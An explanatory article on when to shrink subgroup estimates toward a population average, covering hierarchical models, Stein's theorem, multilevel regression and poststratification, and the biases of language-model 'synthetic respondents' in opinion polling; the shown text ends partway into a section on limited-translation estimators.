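# When should a model shrink subgroup values toward a population average?

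## Small groups, noisy estimates and synthetic respondents

Shrinkage is a way to estimate many related quantities at once, such as the share of each of fifty groups that supports a law. A statistician moves each group's estimate part of the way toward an average of the groups, or toward what a model predicts for that group. Because data on small groups are noisy, this usually lowers the total error across all the groups. But it can make the estimates less accurate for groups whose views really are unusual, because it moves them toward an average that does not describe those groups. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have also used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate what groups of people think. These estimates can also be too close to the average or too far from it, but the direction of the error has little to do with how much evidence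 exists about the group.

### A poll with 25 respondents from one group

Suppose 55% of respondents in a national poll support some policy. The sample includes 25 people from a small religious minority, and support among them is 30% after weighting. What should the pollster report for the group?

The 30% is unreliable because it comes from only 25 people, and another random sample of 25 from the same group would probably have given a different figure. The standard error measures by how much such figures typically differ from the true share. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, it is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 10 percentage points here. The margin of error reported in newspapers is roughly twice the standard error, so the poll is compatible with support between about 10% and about 50%.

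The national figure lies just outside that range, 2.5 standard errors away. A gap that large would occur by chance in about one group in eighty. For a single group that the pollster picked in advance, this is decent evidence of a real difference. But pollsters break their samples down by religion, race, age, region and combinations of these, and readers notice the odd results. Among eighty groups of this size, we would expect about one gap this large even if every group truly stood at 55%. Even if this group does differ, the 25-point gap may well overstate the difference. If the true value were 40%, about one sample in six would still show 30% or less.

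Real polls are noisier than the formula implies. *Sample sizes and margins of error, 2025 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2025), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, gives a margin of error of 1.9 points for all 5,022 respondents, 6.0 points for the 512 Black adults and 8.9 points for the 211 Asian adults. Under simple random sampling, the margin for Asian adults would be 6.7 points; the survey's design and weighting add the rest. If the same proportional increase applied to a group of 25 respondents, the standard error would rise from 10 points to about 13. Pew typically cannot report the views of smaller religious groups because its usual surveys reach too few of their members.

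A pollster could report the national figure of 55% for the group, but that figure may be wrong for them. It is a precise estimate for the whole country, and the group's 25 respondents hardly affect it. The risk seems to grow as groups are defined more specifically. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, examined every combination of identities with at least 20 respondents across 15 waves of Pew's survey panel, and found that opinion became 2.5 times more distinctive as identities intersected. The national figure can be least accurate for the groups with the fewest respondents, where pollsters are most tempted to use it.

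### Bias, variance and pooling

The true value is what a full count of the group would show. The direct estimate, here 30%, uses only the group's own respondents. Bias and variance describe how a method's estimates would behave if the same poll were run many times with fresh samples. Bias is the distance between the average of the estimates and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average, so a standard error of 10 points means a variance of 100. Mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, is the average squared distance between the estimates and the true value, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance.

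No pooling means reporting each group's direct estimate, and complete pooling means reporting the national figure for every group. Partial pooling, which is what statisticians usually mean by shrinkage, uses a weighted average of the two.

Suppose the group's true value is 40%. The direct estimate then has no bias and a variance of about 100, so its mean squared error is about 100. Complete pooling has almost no variance, but it is 15 points too high every time, which gives a mean squared error of about 225. A pollster who goes halfway would report 42.5% in this poll, but over many repetitions the method would average 47.5%, a bias of 7.5 points, or about 56 when squared. Halving the influence of the 25 respondents also cuts the variance to a quarter, or 25, so the mean squared error is about 81. The halfway estimate has the lowest error of the three, even though it is biased.

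If the true value had been 50%, complete pooling would have had the smallest error, about 25. The pollster doesn't know the true value and has to choose the mix on other grounds. A hierarchical model sets it by comparing the noise in each group's data with how much groups generally differ.

Survey researchers constantly face this problem because splitting a sample by one trait after another quickly leaves few respondents in each group. Simmons and Hare (2023) call this the "sparse cell problem" in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*. They recall the Simulmatics Corporation, which pooled old polls for John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign and sorted American voters into 480 types. A single poll of 1,000 people would supply about two respondents per type. The standard remedy today is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), in which an analyst fits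 a partial-pooling model to the answers and averages its predictions, weighted by census counts of each type of person.

### How a language model becomes an estimator of opinion

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, given the text so far, and researchers can use these probabilities to estimate opinion. A researcher describes a person or group, adds a survey question with its answer options, and examines the model's output. The result is called a synthetic respondent, and a collection of them is called a synthetic or "silicon" sample.

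A model may return a single answer or a probability for each option. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) obtained these probabilities from models with public weights by computing how likely each model was to produce each answer option, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The choice of method affects the result a good deal. Suppose the model gives each of 25 described members of the small group a 55% probability of supporting a policy. If the researcher records only the most likely answer, all 25 support it. Drawing each answer at random according to its probability gives about 14 supporters, and averaging the probabilities gives 55% support.

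*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023) was the first test of synthetic respondents and introduced the name "silicon sampling". The researchers used GPT-3, a now obsolete text predictor that OpenAI released in 2020. For each participant in a large US election survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory from recorded traits such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then added an unfinished sentence about whom the speaker had voted for and recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name.

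Argyle and colleagues took the backstories from real participants because the people who write most of the text on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. Without backstories, GPT-3's guesses would reflect the wrong mix of people. The researchers took the mix from a representative survey and used the model only for the answer each kind of person would give. Poststratification similarly takes the mix from census counts. But in MRP the answer for each kind of person comes from respondents, while in silicon sampling it comes from patterns in text.

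GPT-3's estimate of Mitt Romney's 2012 vote share was 39.1%, close to the survey's 40.4%. Its estimate for Donald Trump in 2020 was further off, at 47.2% against the survey's 41.2%. Among pure independents in 2020, the model's predicted vote matched the person's own only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with at least 77% for every other subgroup the team examined for that year.

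*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) lists several uses for synthetic respondents: piloting surveys, testing questionnaire items, estimating how opinion is distributed and standing in for study participants. Wang and colleagues report that researchers also use them to fill in answers that real respondents skipped and to predict answers to questions nobody has asked yet, and that market-research firms such as Toluna and Qualtrics sell synthetic panels. As an experiment in 2026, Pew built "digital twins" of its own panellists by giving a model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its methods, explained that Pew interviews only real people for the results it reports. By October, Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, counted synthetic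 surveys among the reasons that year's US elections were hard to poll.

People also use models this way informally, without a researcher, when they ask a chatbot what members of a minority religion think about a policy. The chatbot gives a fluent summary but no sample size.

Adding synthetic respondents reduces variance but does not change bias. They are attractive for small groups because, where a poll reached 25 members, a researcher can cheaply generate 10,000 synthetic ones and reduce the standard error to half a percentage point. But that standard error only measures how precisely the researcher knows the model's own figure.

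The bias can be large enough to make tiny human samples competitive. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six language models with the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The average of just two randomly chosen people was closer to the true population mean than the synthetic average in 60.8% of cases, and a sample of 16 people was clearly more reliable. An average of two people is very noisy, so a method that is usually less accurate must have large errors. For subgroups, Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found that three leading models did worse than complete pooling, which assigns every group the survey's average answer.

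### Averages, differences and spread

An estimate can serve one purpose and fail another. Someone may want the group's average, meaning the share of its members who support the policy, or the mean answer on a scale. Someone else may want the difference between groups, or the spread of views inside one group. (Predicting what a particular person will answer is a further task, which Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both test separately.)

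Wang and colleagues measure the error in a group's overall answers with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between estimated and real shares across all answer options. If the group's true support is 40% and the estimate is 55%, the estimate is 15 points too high on support and 15 too low on opposition, so the distance is 15 points. To measure error in the differences between groups, they take the gap between two groups in the share choosing answers on one side of the scale, and compare the model's gap with the human one.

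These measures can easily disagree. Suppose the true values are 55% for the country and 40% for the small group, and a model estimates 45% and 30%. Both estimates are 10 points too low, but the 15-point difference between them is correct. The reverse happens when a pollster applies complete pooling to a dozen groups whose true values all lie between 50% and 60%. If every group is assigned 55%, no estimate is off by more than 5 points. That is accurate enough for a reader who only wants a rough level for each group, but a reader who wants to know whether religion matters for opinion on the policy would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

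In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, while Wang and colleagues found that models made groups look more alike than they are. A user who has checked only the national total cannot tell which error is present.

Spread adds information only when a question has more than two answers, because on a yes-or-no question the share of supporters already determines how divided the group is. On a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, a group split evenly between the two extremes has an average of 3, and so does a group in which everybody picks the middle option. An estimate that confused the two would get the average right, along with its difference from any other group's average, but would make a sharply divided group look uniformly neutral.

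Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found in *Plausible but Not Valid* that models' answers bunch toward the centre of the scale where people choose strong agreement or disagreement. They also found that comparisons based on correlation, a common check on synthetic data, do not reveal this bunching. Correlation measures whether high answers in one set go with high answers in the other, so it would not change if every answer in one set moved halfway toward the middle of the scale.

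## How a hierarchical model sets the amount of shrinkage

A pollster who moves the small group's estimate halfway to the national figure, from 30% to 42.5%, needs a reason for choosing halfway. A hierarchical model bases the amount on how much of the variation among direct estimates comes from real differences between groups rather than from sampling. The larger that share, the more weight a group's own data should get.

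The model has two levels:

y_j ~ N(θ_j, σ_j²)

θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²)

N(a, b) is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean a and variance b. The upper line describes the poll, in which the direct estimate y_j varies around the group's true value θ_j with sampling variance σ_j². Survey organisations can usually calculate σ_j² from the survey's design, without assuming anything about how groups differ (*On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, 2026). The lower line describes the population, in which true values vary around an average μ with between-group variance τ². If τ is 10 points, about two-thirds of the groups have true values within 10 points of μ. The average μ counts every group equally, whatever its size, but the national 55% is close enough for this example.

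### The weight on a group's own data

Partial pooling estimates the group's value as w·y_j + (1−w)·μ. The error of this estimate has two parts. Sampling contributes w(y_j − θ_j), and ignoring part of the group's real difference contributes (1−w)(μ − θ_j). The two are unrelated, so over many groups and samples the expected squared error is

w²σ_j² + (1−w)²τ².

A larger w raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the pooling weight with the smallest error:

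w_j = τ²/(τ² + σ_j²).

The remaining expected squared error is w_j·σ_j², which is always less than the direct estimate's σ_j². This derivation doesn't require normal distributions. If both levels are normal, the result is also the Bayesian estimate, and no rule of any form has a lower expected squared error.

In the poll, σ is about 10 points. If τ is also 10, the weight is one half and the group's estimate moves from 30% to 42.5%. The average squared error for groups of this size falls from 100 to 50, so a typical error is about 7 points instead of 10. The halfway estimate had an average squared error of 81 in the earlier example because that group's true value was 15 points from the average, farther than most. If the poll had reached 400 members of the group, sixteen times as many, σ would fall to a quarter, or 2.5 points. The weight would rise to 100/106.25, or 94%, and the estimate would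 move only to about 31.5%.

On a question that divides people fairly evenly, a single answer has a variance of about 2,500 squared points, so σ_j² is about 2,500/n_j for a group with n_j respondents. The weight is then about n_j/(n_j + 2,500/τ²). This means the population average counts as much as 2,500/τ² respondents from the group, which is 25 when τ is 10 points, 100 when τ is 5, and about six when τ is 20. The table shows the estimate for a group whose direct estimate is 30% when the average is 55%.

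| Respondents in the group | τ = 5 points | τ = 10 points | τ = 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 42.5% | 35% |
| 100 | 42.5% | 35% | 31.5% |
| 400 | 35% | 31.5% | 30.4% |

When groups differ in sample size, shrinkage can change their order. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) analysed blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate had 29% more infections than its age mix would predict, with a standard error of 30 points. The next city had 21% more, with a standard error of about 4 points. After shrinkage toward zero, the first city's excess was 3.5% and the second's was 19%.

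### Estimating how much groups differ

The pollster still needs a value for τ, which can be estimated from the other groups but not from the 25 respondents alone. Direct estimates vary across groups because the true values differ and because each sample has random error, and these two variances add. The variance of the direct estimates should therefore be about τ² + σ², so subtracting the sampling variance σ² gives an estimate of τ².

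If the direct estimates for forty groups of 25 respondents each have a standard deviation of about 14 points, their variance is about 200. Sampling accounts for 100 of that, which leaves about 100 for real differences between the groups, so τ is about 10 points. If the standard deviation had been 10 points, sampling would have explained all of the variation.

Efron and Morris's best-known example works the same way. They took the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players after each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and used them to predict the players' averages for the rest of the season. The early averages had a standard deviation of about .070. Chance alone would produce about .066 over 45 at-bats if all 18 players were equally good. The early averages therefore greatly exaggerated the differences between players, and Efron and Morris moved each average 79% of the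 way toward the common mean. On the scale they used, this reduced the total squared error of the predictions from 17.56 to 5.01. The shrunken average was closer to the player's average for the rest of the season in 15 of the 18 cases.

When groups differ in size, there is no single sampling variance to subtract. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) describes a method that instead finds the τ² at which the observed deviations match their expected size overall. The method divides each group's squared deviation from its predicted value by τ² + σ_j², the expected squared deviation under the model, and adds up the results. At the correct τ², the sum should be about equal to the number of groups minus the number of coefficients estimated for the predictions. If the sum is too small even when τ² is zero, the statistician uses zero.

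The estimate of τ can easily be zero when there are few groups. Suppose the true τ equals σ, so that the right weight is one half. With five groups of equal size, chance makes the observed spread small enough to give an estimate of zero about one time in four. With ten groups this happens about one time in eight, and with twenty about one time in thirty. An estimate of zero sets every w_j to zero, so the model pools completely, even for groups with hundreds of respondents.

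Such a zero usually doesn't show that the groups agree. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) discusses scores for heart bypass surgery outcomes at ten New York hospitals. The scores are scaled so that each has a sampling variance of 1 and the state average is about 0. If all ten hospitals were equally good, the squared scores would add up to about 10. They add up to 11.62, a difference that chance could easily produce. But as Morris and Lysy remark, most doctors would not believe that all hospitals are equally effective. There are too few data to show how much the hospitals differ.

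Estimates of τ² become more precise with more groups, but slowly. Even with 36 cities, Efron and Morris treated values of τ² from .0040 to .0372 as plausible, around a best estimate of .0122. A city with a standard error of .115 would get 23% of the weight on its own data at the lower limit and 74% at the upper. *Estimating the prevalence of anemia rates among children under five* (2022), a study of districts in Peru, lists four ways to estimate τ² from the same spread. The choice can matter when there are few groups. For the baseball players, simply subtracting variances would leave about 11% of the weight on each player's own average, while Efron and Morris's formula leaves 21%.

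A fully Bayesian analysis avoids setting τ to exactly zero. The analyst gives τ a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, then averages the weights over all values of τ according to how plausible each is after seeing the data. Because zero is only one of those values, the group's own data always keeps some weight. Morris and Lysy favour a prior that spreads evenly over all values of τ². With only a handful of groups, however, the choice of prior strongly influences the answer.

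The estimate of τ² can also be too large. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) describes how one or more outlying areas can inflate it until practically no shrinkage remains. For example, with twenty groups of 25 respondents and τ at 5 points, each group's own data should get 20% of the weight. If one group is 50 points from the rest, it adds about 125 to the estimated variance and raises that weight to 60% for all twenty. The estimates for the other nineteen then keep much of their noise. One remedy is a second-level distribution with heavier tails than the normal, which allows for a few extreme groups. The mixture model lets a small proportion of areas come from a distribution with a larger variance.

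Errors in σ_j² also affect the amount of shrinkage. The model treats the sampling variances as known, but *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) notes that in practice they are noisy estimates too, which statisticians usually smooth before using. The problem is worst in the smallest groups. If all five respondents from a group oppose a policy, the usual formula gives a sampling variance of zero, and the model would not shrink the group's estimate at all. In *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025), the formula gave a variance at or near zero, or none at all, for 12 of 300 areas. The researchers added to each of these areas an imaginary cluster of respondents with the same prevalence as the larger region around it.

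### Stein's theorem

All this assumes that the groups' true values scatter around a common average. But a theorem from the 1950s shows that, under certain conditions, pooling lowers the total error whatever the true values are. This gives a reason to let answers from Catholics affect an estimate for Buddhists even for someone who rejects the assumption.

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, considered someone who estimates several averages at once and wants the smallest sum of squared errors. The obvious approach is to estimate each average from its own data. Stein proved that with one or two averages no other method is at least as good for all true values and better for some. With three or more, such a method exists. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for one. For k groups with the same sampling variance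 σ², it is

estimate_j = μ₀ + (1 − (k−2)σ²/S)·(y_j − μ₀),

where μ₀ is any target chosen in advance and S is the sum of the squared distances (y_j − μ₀)².

The formula resembles partial pooling. Efron and Morris showed that if the true values do come from a normal distribution around μ₀, then (k−2)σ²/S is an unbiased estimate of σ²/(σ²+τ²), the weight that partial pooling puts on the average. James and Stein's method therefore sets the amount of shrinkage from the spread of the groups. When the groups are widely spread, S is large and the estimates shrink little.

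The guarantee requires at least three groups, whose direct estimates must be independent and normally distributed with the same known sampling variance. It applies to the sum of squared errors, with every group counted equally. The true values can be anything, even completely unrelated to each other.

Stein explained informally why this should work. Sampling error pushes estimates away from any fixed target more than toward it, so on average S exceeds the corresponding sum for the true values by kσ². With many groups, the direct estimates are therefore almost certainly too spread out as a set, and pulling them in corrects this even though nobody knows which ones are too high or too low.

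The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof. Measure everything in units that make σ equal to 1, and let the target be zero. For any method, the expected total error equals the expected squared distance between the estimates and the data, minus k, plus twice the sum of the covariances between each estimate and its own data point. The covariances measure how closely the estimates follow the noise. For direct estimates the distance is zero and the covariances add up to k, so the total error is k. The James–Stein formula moves the estimates away from the data, which adds (k−2)² times the expected value of 1/S. It also reduces the sum of the covariances by exactly that amount, and the covariances count twice. The total error is therefore

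k − (k−2)²·E[1/S],

which is below k whenever k is at least three.

Shrinkage reduces error most when the true values are close to the target, μ₀. If they all equal μ₀, the total error is only 2 however many groups there are, whereas ten groups would have a total error of 10 without shrinkage. As the true values move away from μ₀, the error for ten groups rises toward 10 without reaching it. For the ten hospitals, the formula moves every score 68.8% of the way to the state average, and Morris and Lysy estimate that this reduces the total error from 10 to about 4.5. The best hospital's score drops from 2.05 to 0.64.

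Estimating τ from the data adds surprisingly little error. Suppose ten groups have true values that vary around a known average with τ equal to σ. Someone who knew τ could reduce the total error from 10 to 5. The James–Stein error is 6, according to the textbook chapter's formula.

If S is very small, (k−2)σ²/S exceeds one and the formula moves each estimate past the target. Efron and Morris cap the factor at one, which lowers the total error further. The cap can also produce complete pooling, as it would have for the ten hospitals if their squared scores had added up to 8 or less.

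Stein's theorem supports ordinary polling practice less than it may seem to. Polls almost never reach equal numbers from each group, so the variances of the group estimates usually differ. Morris and Lysy report that Morris, after years of work on medical data, had never seen a set with equal variances. When variances differ greatly, keeping the guarantee for every possible set of true values requires what they call "reverse shrinkage", in which the noisiest estimates move less than the accurate ones. The hierarchical model shrinks noisy estimates more, as common sense suggests, but its justification depends on assuming that the groups' true values share a distribution. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the total error across groups, so a group far from the target can end up with a larger error than before.

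### What to shrink toward

The theorem allows any target that the analyst fixes in advance, and Stein acknowledged that the choice is arbitrary. The choice matters a great deal in practice, because pooling reduces error most when the target is close to the true values. The simplest target is the average of the groups, which Efron and Morris used for the baseball players. Estimating that average from the same data changes k−2 in the formula to k−3, so the method needs at least four groups.

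Shrinking toward an overall average makes sense if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst knows of no relevant differences between them before seeing the answers. Usually the analyst does know of some. For example, if the small religious minority is much younger than the country as a whole, and young people everywhere tend to oppose the policy, then 55% is not a sensible guess for that minority.

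A regression can use this knowledge to predict each group's value from characteristics such as average age or income, and the model then shrinks the direct estimate toward that prediction. The prediction for group j replaces μ in the two-level model, and τ² now measures only the differences between groups that the characteristics don't explain. Suppose the regression predicts 40% for the minority and the remaining τ is 5 points. With 25 respondents, the direct estimate of 30% gets a weight of 20%, so the combined estimate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 40 = 38%. If the model is right, the average squared error for such groups is 20, compared with 50 when the target was the overall average and τ was 10. But 80% of the weight is now on a prediction from a regression fitted mostly to other groups.

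Statisticians call this the Fay–Herriot model, after the two people who introduced it in 1979 to estimate income per person in American places with fewer than 1,000 people. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* reports that the US Census Bureau adopted the method. *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021) reports that a US government programme uses it to estimate poverty in each county. The Peruvian study explains that the basic version assumes a characteristic is related to the outcome in the same way everywhere. If young people oppose the policy in most groups but support it in the minority, the regression moves the minority's estimate in the wrong direction.

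In an example from *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, doctors scored the kidney function of 157 healthy volunteers, and the scores declined with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while the regression line's value at that age was −1.46. Assuming a sampling variance of 1, the James–Stein formula puts about 70% of the weight on the volunteer's own score and the rest on the line, which gives an estimate of about −0.45. For a new 55-year-old who has not taken the test, the estimate is the line's value. Similarly, the estimate for a group that a poll missed entirely comes only from the model's prediction.

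A software default can also set the target without the analyst noticing. *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions* (Kowal and Lee, 2026) examines how statistical programs handle categories such as race or religion by default. They use one category as a reference and describe the others by their differences from it. If the analyst then shrinks those differences toward zero, each group's estimate moves toward that of the reference group, which is commonly a dominant one, such as white people, men or Protestants. In the poll, if Protestants were the reference group and 62% of them supported the policy, the minority's estimate would move toward 62% instead of 55%.

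The simplest version of the default also makes the odd assumption that the expected squared difference between two minority groups is twice that between either one and the reference group. Kowal and Lee's alternative removes the reference group's special role by measuring each group's difference from an average that weights groups by their share of the sample. If one group makes up 80% of the sample, though, the average will still mostly reflect that group's opinion.

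A model can also shrink a group's estimate toward those of the groups most like it. Models usually treat age brackets as separate categories with no order, so the answers of people in their twenties influence the estimate for the oldest bracket as much as those of people in their sixties. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (Gao, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) instead uses priors that link neighbouring brackets. In one version, each bracket's effect is a fraction ρ of the previous bracket's effect plus a random change, and the model estimates ρ from the data. Another version, a random walk, fixes ρ at one, so each bracket starts from its neighbour's value. In the paper's simulated surveys where people aged 61 to 80 responded at unrepresentative rates, the random walk gave the least biased estimates for subgroups. Similar priors can link neighbouring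 districts on a map.

### Multilevel regression and poststratification, step by step

MRP applies these ideas to many overlapping categories at once. The analyst first divides the population into cells, one for each combination of characteristics. Gao and colleagues' simulation used 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.), 12 age brackets and 4 income levels, which makes 2,448 cells. Even a survey of 5,000 people would leave many cells empty.

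The multilevel regression then predicts the probability that a person supports the policy from an overall level plus an effect for each of the person's categories. The model adds these effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of support divided by the probability of opposition, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. An overall level of 55% corresponds to log-odds of 0.20. If a person's state lowers the log-odds by 0.60 and their age bracket raises them by 0.20, the result is −0.20, or 45% support.

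The model uses the survey to estimate a separate between-group variance for the state, age and income effects, and shrinks each set of effects accordingly. If age hardly matters for a question, its estimated variance is small and the estimates for the age brackets move close together, while those for the states may stay well apart. States with few respondents move furthest toward their predicted values. In Gao and colleagues' model, a state's prediction depends on its region, its vote in the previous presidential election and its share of religious conservatives.

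The fitted model can then predict support in every cell, including the empty ones, by adding up the relevant effects. The simplest version has no separate effect for the combination of a state and an age bracket, so its estimate is wrong in any cell where the two effects don't simply add up. Analysts can include effects for combinations and shrink them in the same way, but these are estimated from far fewer respondents.

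Poststratification, the last step, weights the cells' predictions by the census counts:

θ_S = Σ N_j·θ_j / Σ N_j,

where the sums run over all cells in the area or group S, N_j is the number of people in cell j and θ_j is now the predicted support there.

A simple example is a state with only two cells, graduates and everyone else. The model predicts 60% support among graduates and 40% among the rest. Graduates answer polls more readily and make up 60% of the state's respondents, so averaging over the respondents would give 52%. According to the census, graduates are only 30% of the state's adults, so poststratification gives 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40, or 46%.

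This step corrects the mix of people but doesn't change any cell's estimate, so it cannot fix an estimate that the regression has shrunk too far. It also assumes that the respondents in each cell represent everyone in that cell. If graduates who answer polls are more supportive than graduates who don't, census weights will not correct the error.

Poststratification needs a census table that counts people with every combination of characteristics, but *Bounding MrP* (Marbach 2026) explains that such tables are often missing. Privacy rules limit how finely statistical agencies can break down small areas, and censuses rarely ask about the strongest predictors of opinion, such as party identification. The US census doesn't ask about religion, so a pollster couldn't use it to count the minority in the example by age or education.

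The census often gives totals for each characteristic but not for their combinations. Suppose half of all adults in the two-cell state are under 45, but the number of graduates among them is unknown. The model predicts 70% support among young graduates, 50% among older graduates, 45% among young non-graduates and 35% among older non-graduates. A common solution is to assume that age and education are independent. Young graduates are then 15% of adults, and the estimate is again 46%. But the census totals would also fit a state where no graduates are young or one where all of them are. Support would be 44.5% in the first case and 47.5% in the second.

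Marbach proposes reporting this whole range, which a computer can calculate for any number of cells. In selected Swiss federal referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to separate places with higher support from those with lower support. A range's width depends on how much the effect of one characteristic varies with another. If graduates were 20 points more supportive at every age, the overlap between age and education would not affect the estimate.

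Estimating opinion on several questions together leaves still fewer respondents in each cell. Goplerud and Auslen (2025), in *Multivariate MRP*, studied how many people in each US state hold particular combinations of views, and found that even very large surveys have too few respondents per state once they combine two or three questions. They treat each combination of answers, such as "Democrat and in favour", as a single response and fit one multilevel model to all the combinations, so that the states share information about each of them. The poststratification step stays the same.

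## Which groups gain from shrinkage and which lose

By Stein's theorem, shrinkage lowers the total error across all groups, but someone who wants to know what one religious minority thinks cares about the error for that group. Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate for groups whose true values lie near the average and less accurate for groups whose true values lie far from it. The distance at which pooling starts to reduce accuracy depends on how noisy the group's own data are and how much groups generally differ.

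### The error for one group

Let δ be the distance between the group's true value and the average, and suppose the pollster knows both μ and τ. Averaged over all groups, partial pooling has an expected squared error of w²σ² + (1−w)²τ². For one particular group, δ² takes the place of τ², because pooling biases that group's estimate by (1−w)δ:

w²σ² + (1−w)²δ².

Groups with the same sampling variance get the same pooling weight, even though a group's squared distance from the population average (δ²) can be much smaller or much larger than the between-group variance (τ²).

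Complete pooling sets w to zero, which leaves an error of δ². The direct estimate has an error of σ², so complete pooling is more accurate only if δ² is below σ². For a group with 25 respondents, this means the group's true value has to be within 10 points of the population average.

Partial pooling beats the direct estimate if w²σ² + (1−w)²δ² is below σ². Rearranging gives δ² < σ²(1+w)/(1−w), and substituting τ²/(τ²+σ²) for w turns this into

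δ² < 2τ² + σ².

When σ and τ are both 10 points, the limit is √300, or 17.3 points. The table shows the mean squared error under each method.

| Distance of the true value from the average | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 points | 100 | 25 | 31 |
| 10 points | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 15 points | 100 | 225 | 81 |
| 20 points | 100 | 400 | 125 |
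| 25 points | 100 | 625 | 181 |
| 40 points | 100 | 1,600 | 425 |

Complete pooling is best for groups within about 6 points of the average, partial pooling is best for groups between about 6 and 17.3 points away, and the direct estimate is best for groups more than 17.3 points away.

If the true values follow a normal distribution, about 8% of groups lie beyond the 17.3-point limit. This share rises as samples grow. With 400 respondents per group, the limit falls to 14.4 points and about 15% of groups lie beyond it. But these groups lose very little, because the model hardly moves their estimates. For a group 25 points from the average, shrinkage would raise the mean squared error from 6.25 to 7.7, and so the typical error from 2.5 points to 2.8.

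The pollster doesn't know δ, the minority's true distance from the average. The group's direct estimate is 25 points below the average, but under the model its true value is most likely about 12.5 points below, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance that δ is beyond the limit, where pooling increases the expected error, is about one in four. Among all groups with a direct estimate 25 points from the average, the pooled estimates would have an average squared error of 50, and the direct estimates about 206. So a surprising poll result is not in itself a good reason to stop pooling.

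That argument relies on the normal distribution at the second level, which makes extreme groups very rare. If extreme groups are more common than the model assumes, a surprising result is more likely to be real. The fixed weight then does badly because (1−w)²δ² has no upper limit. Efron and Morris pointed out this weakness in 1971 and proposed compromises between the pooled and the direct estimate.

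### The worst case for an outlier

The James–Stein formula estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data, so an outlying group reduces the shrinkage applied to every group. This limits how much error shrinkage can add to the outlier's estimate, but the limit is high when there are many groups.

Suppose p groups have the same sampling variance σ². One group, the outlier, has a true value at distance d from the target, and the others have true values equal to the target. The sum S of the squared distances between the raw estimates and the target is then about pσ² + d². For large p, the formula moves each estimate about pσ²/(pσ² + d²) of the way to the target, and the outlier's bias is d times this fraction. The bias is small when d is small, and also when d is very large, because S is then so large that the estimates barely move. The bias is greatest when d² equals pσ². Every estimate then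 moves about halfway to the target, so the outlier's squared bias is about d²/4, or pσ²/4, and its squared error is about p/4 times its sampling variance.

The other groups gain because their estimates move halfway toward a target that is exactly right, which cuts each squared error to about σ²/4. Together they contribute about as much error as the single outlier, so the total is about pσ²/2, half the total for the direct estimates.

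With 50 groups and a standard error of 5 points, shrinkage increases an outlier's error most when the outlier is about 35 points from the target. Its mean squared error then rises from 25 to a little over 300, so its typical error is about 18 points instead of 5. For each of the other 49 groups, the typical error falls to about 2.6 points. The total squared error across all 50 groups still falls by nearly half.

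Efron and Morris give the same k/4 limit for k groups. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) reports numerical searches for the worst case on a single coordinate, which found errors about 2.4 to 7.4 times as large as the direct estimate's.

Less extreme outliers lose less from shrinkage. A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* used nine true values between −0.81 and 1.89 standard errors and a tenth at 4. Over 1,000 data sets, shrinking the estimates toward zero reduced the average squared error for each of the nine but raised it from 1.08 to 2.04 for the tenth. The total across all ten still fell from 10.12 to 8.13.

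If an outlier lies even farther from the target, the other groups lose most of their gain. If the outlier among the 50 groups were 100 points away, shrinkage would reduce the total error by only about 10%. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that James–Stein estimates do much worse than direct estimates for values far from the bulk, and that such values also reduce the overall benefit. The benefit also shrinks in a hierarchical model when one extreme group inflates the estimate of τ².

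*Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* (Morris, 1983) explains how pooling can be expected to help every group and still harm some. If the groups' true values come from a common distribution, and we average over the values each group might have had, then the expected error is the same for every group and lower than without pooling. But once the true values are fixed, only the total expected error across groups is guaranteed to fall, and the error for some groups can rise. A pollster can reasonably expect pooling to help the minority if they know nothing that distinguishes it from other groups, but not if they already know that its views are unusual.

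### Limiting how far an estimate can move

In papers from 1971 and 1972, Efron and Morris developed a compromise that limits how far shrinkage can move any estimate. Their limited-translation estimator follows the James–Stein formula until it has moved an estimate by a set number of standard errors, D, and then moves it no further.

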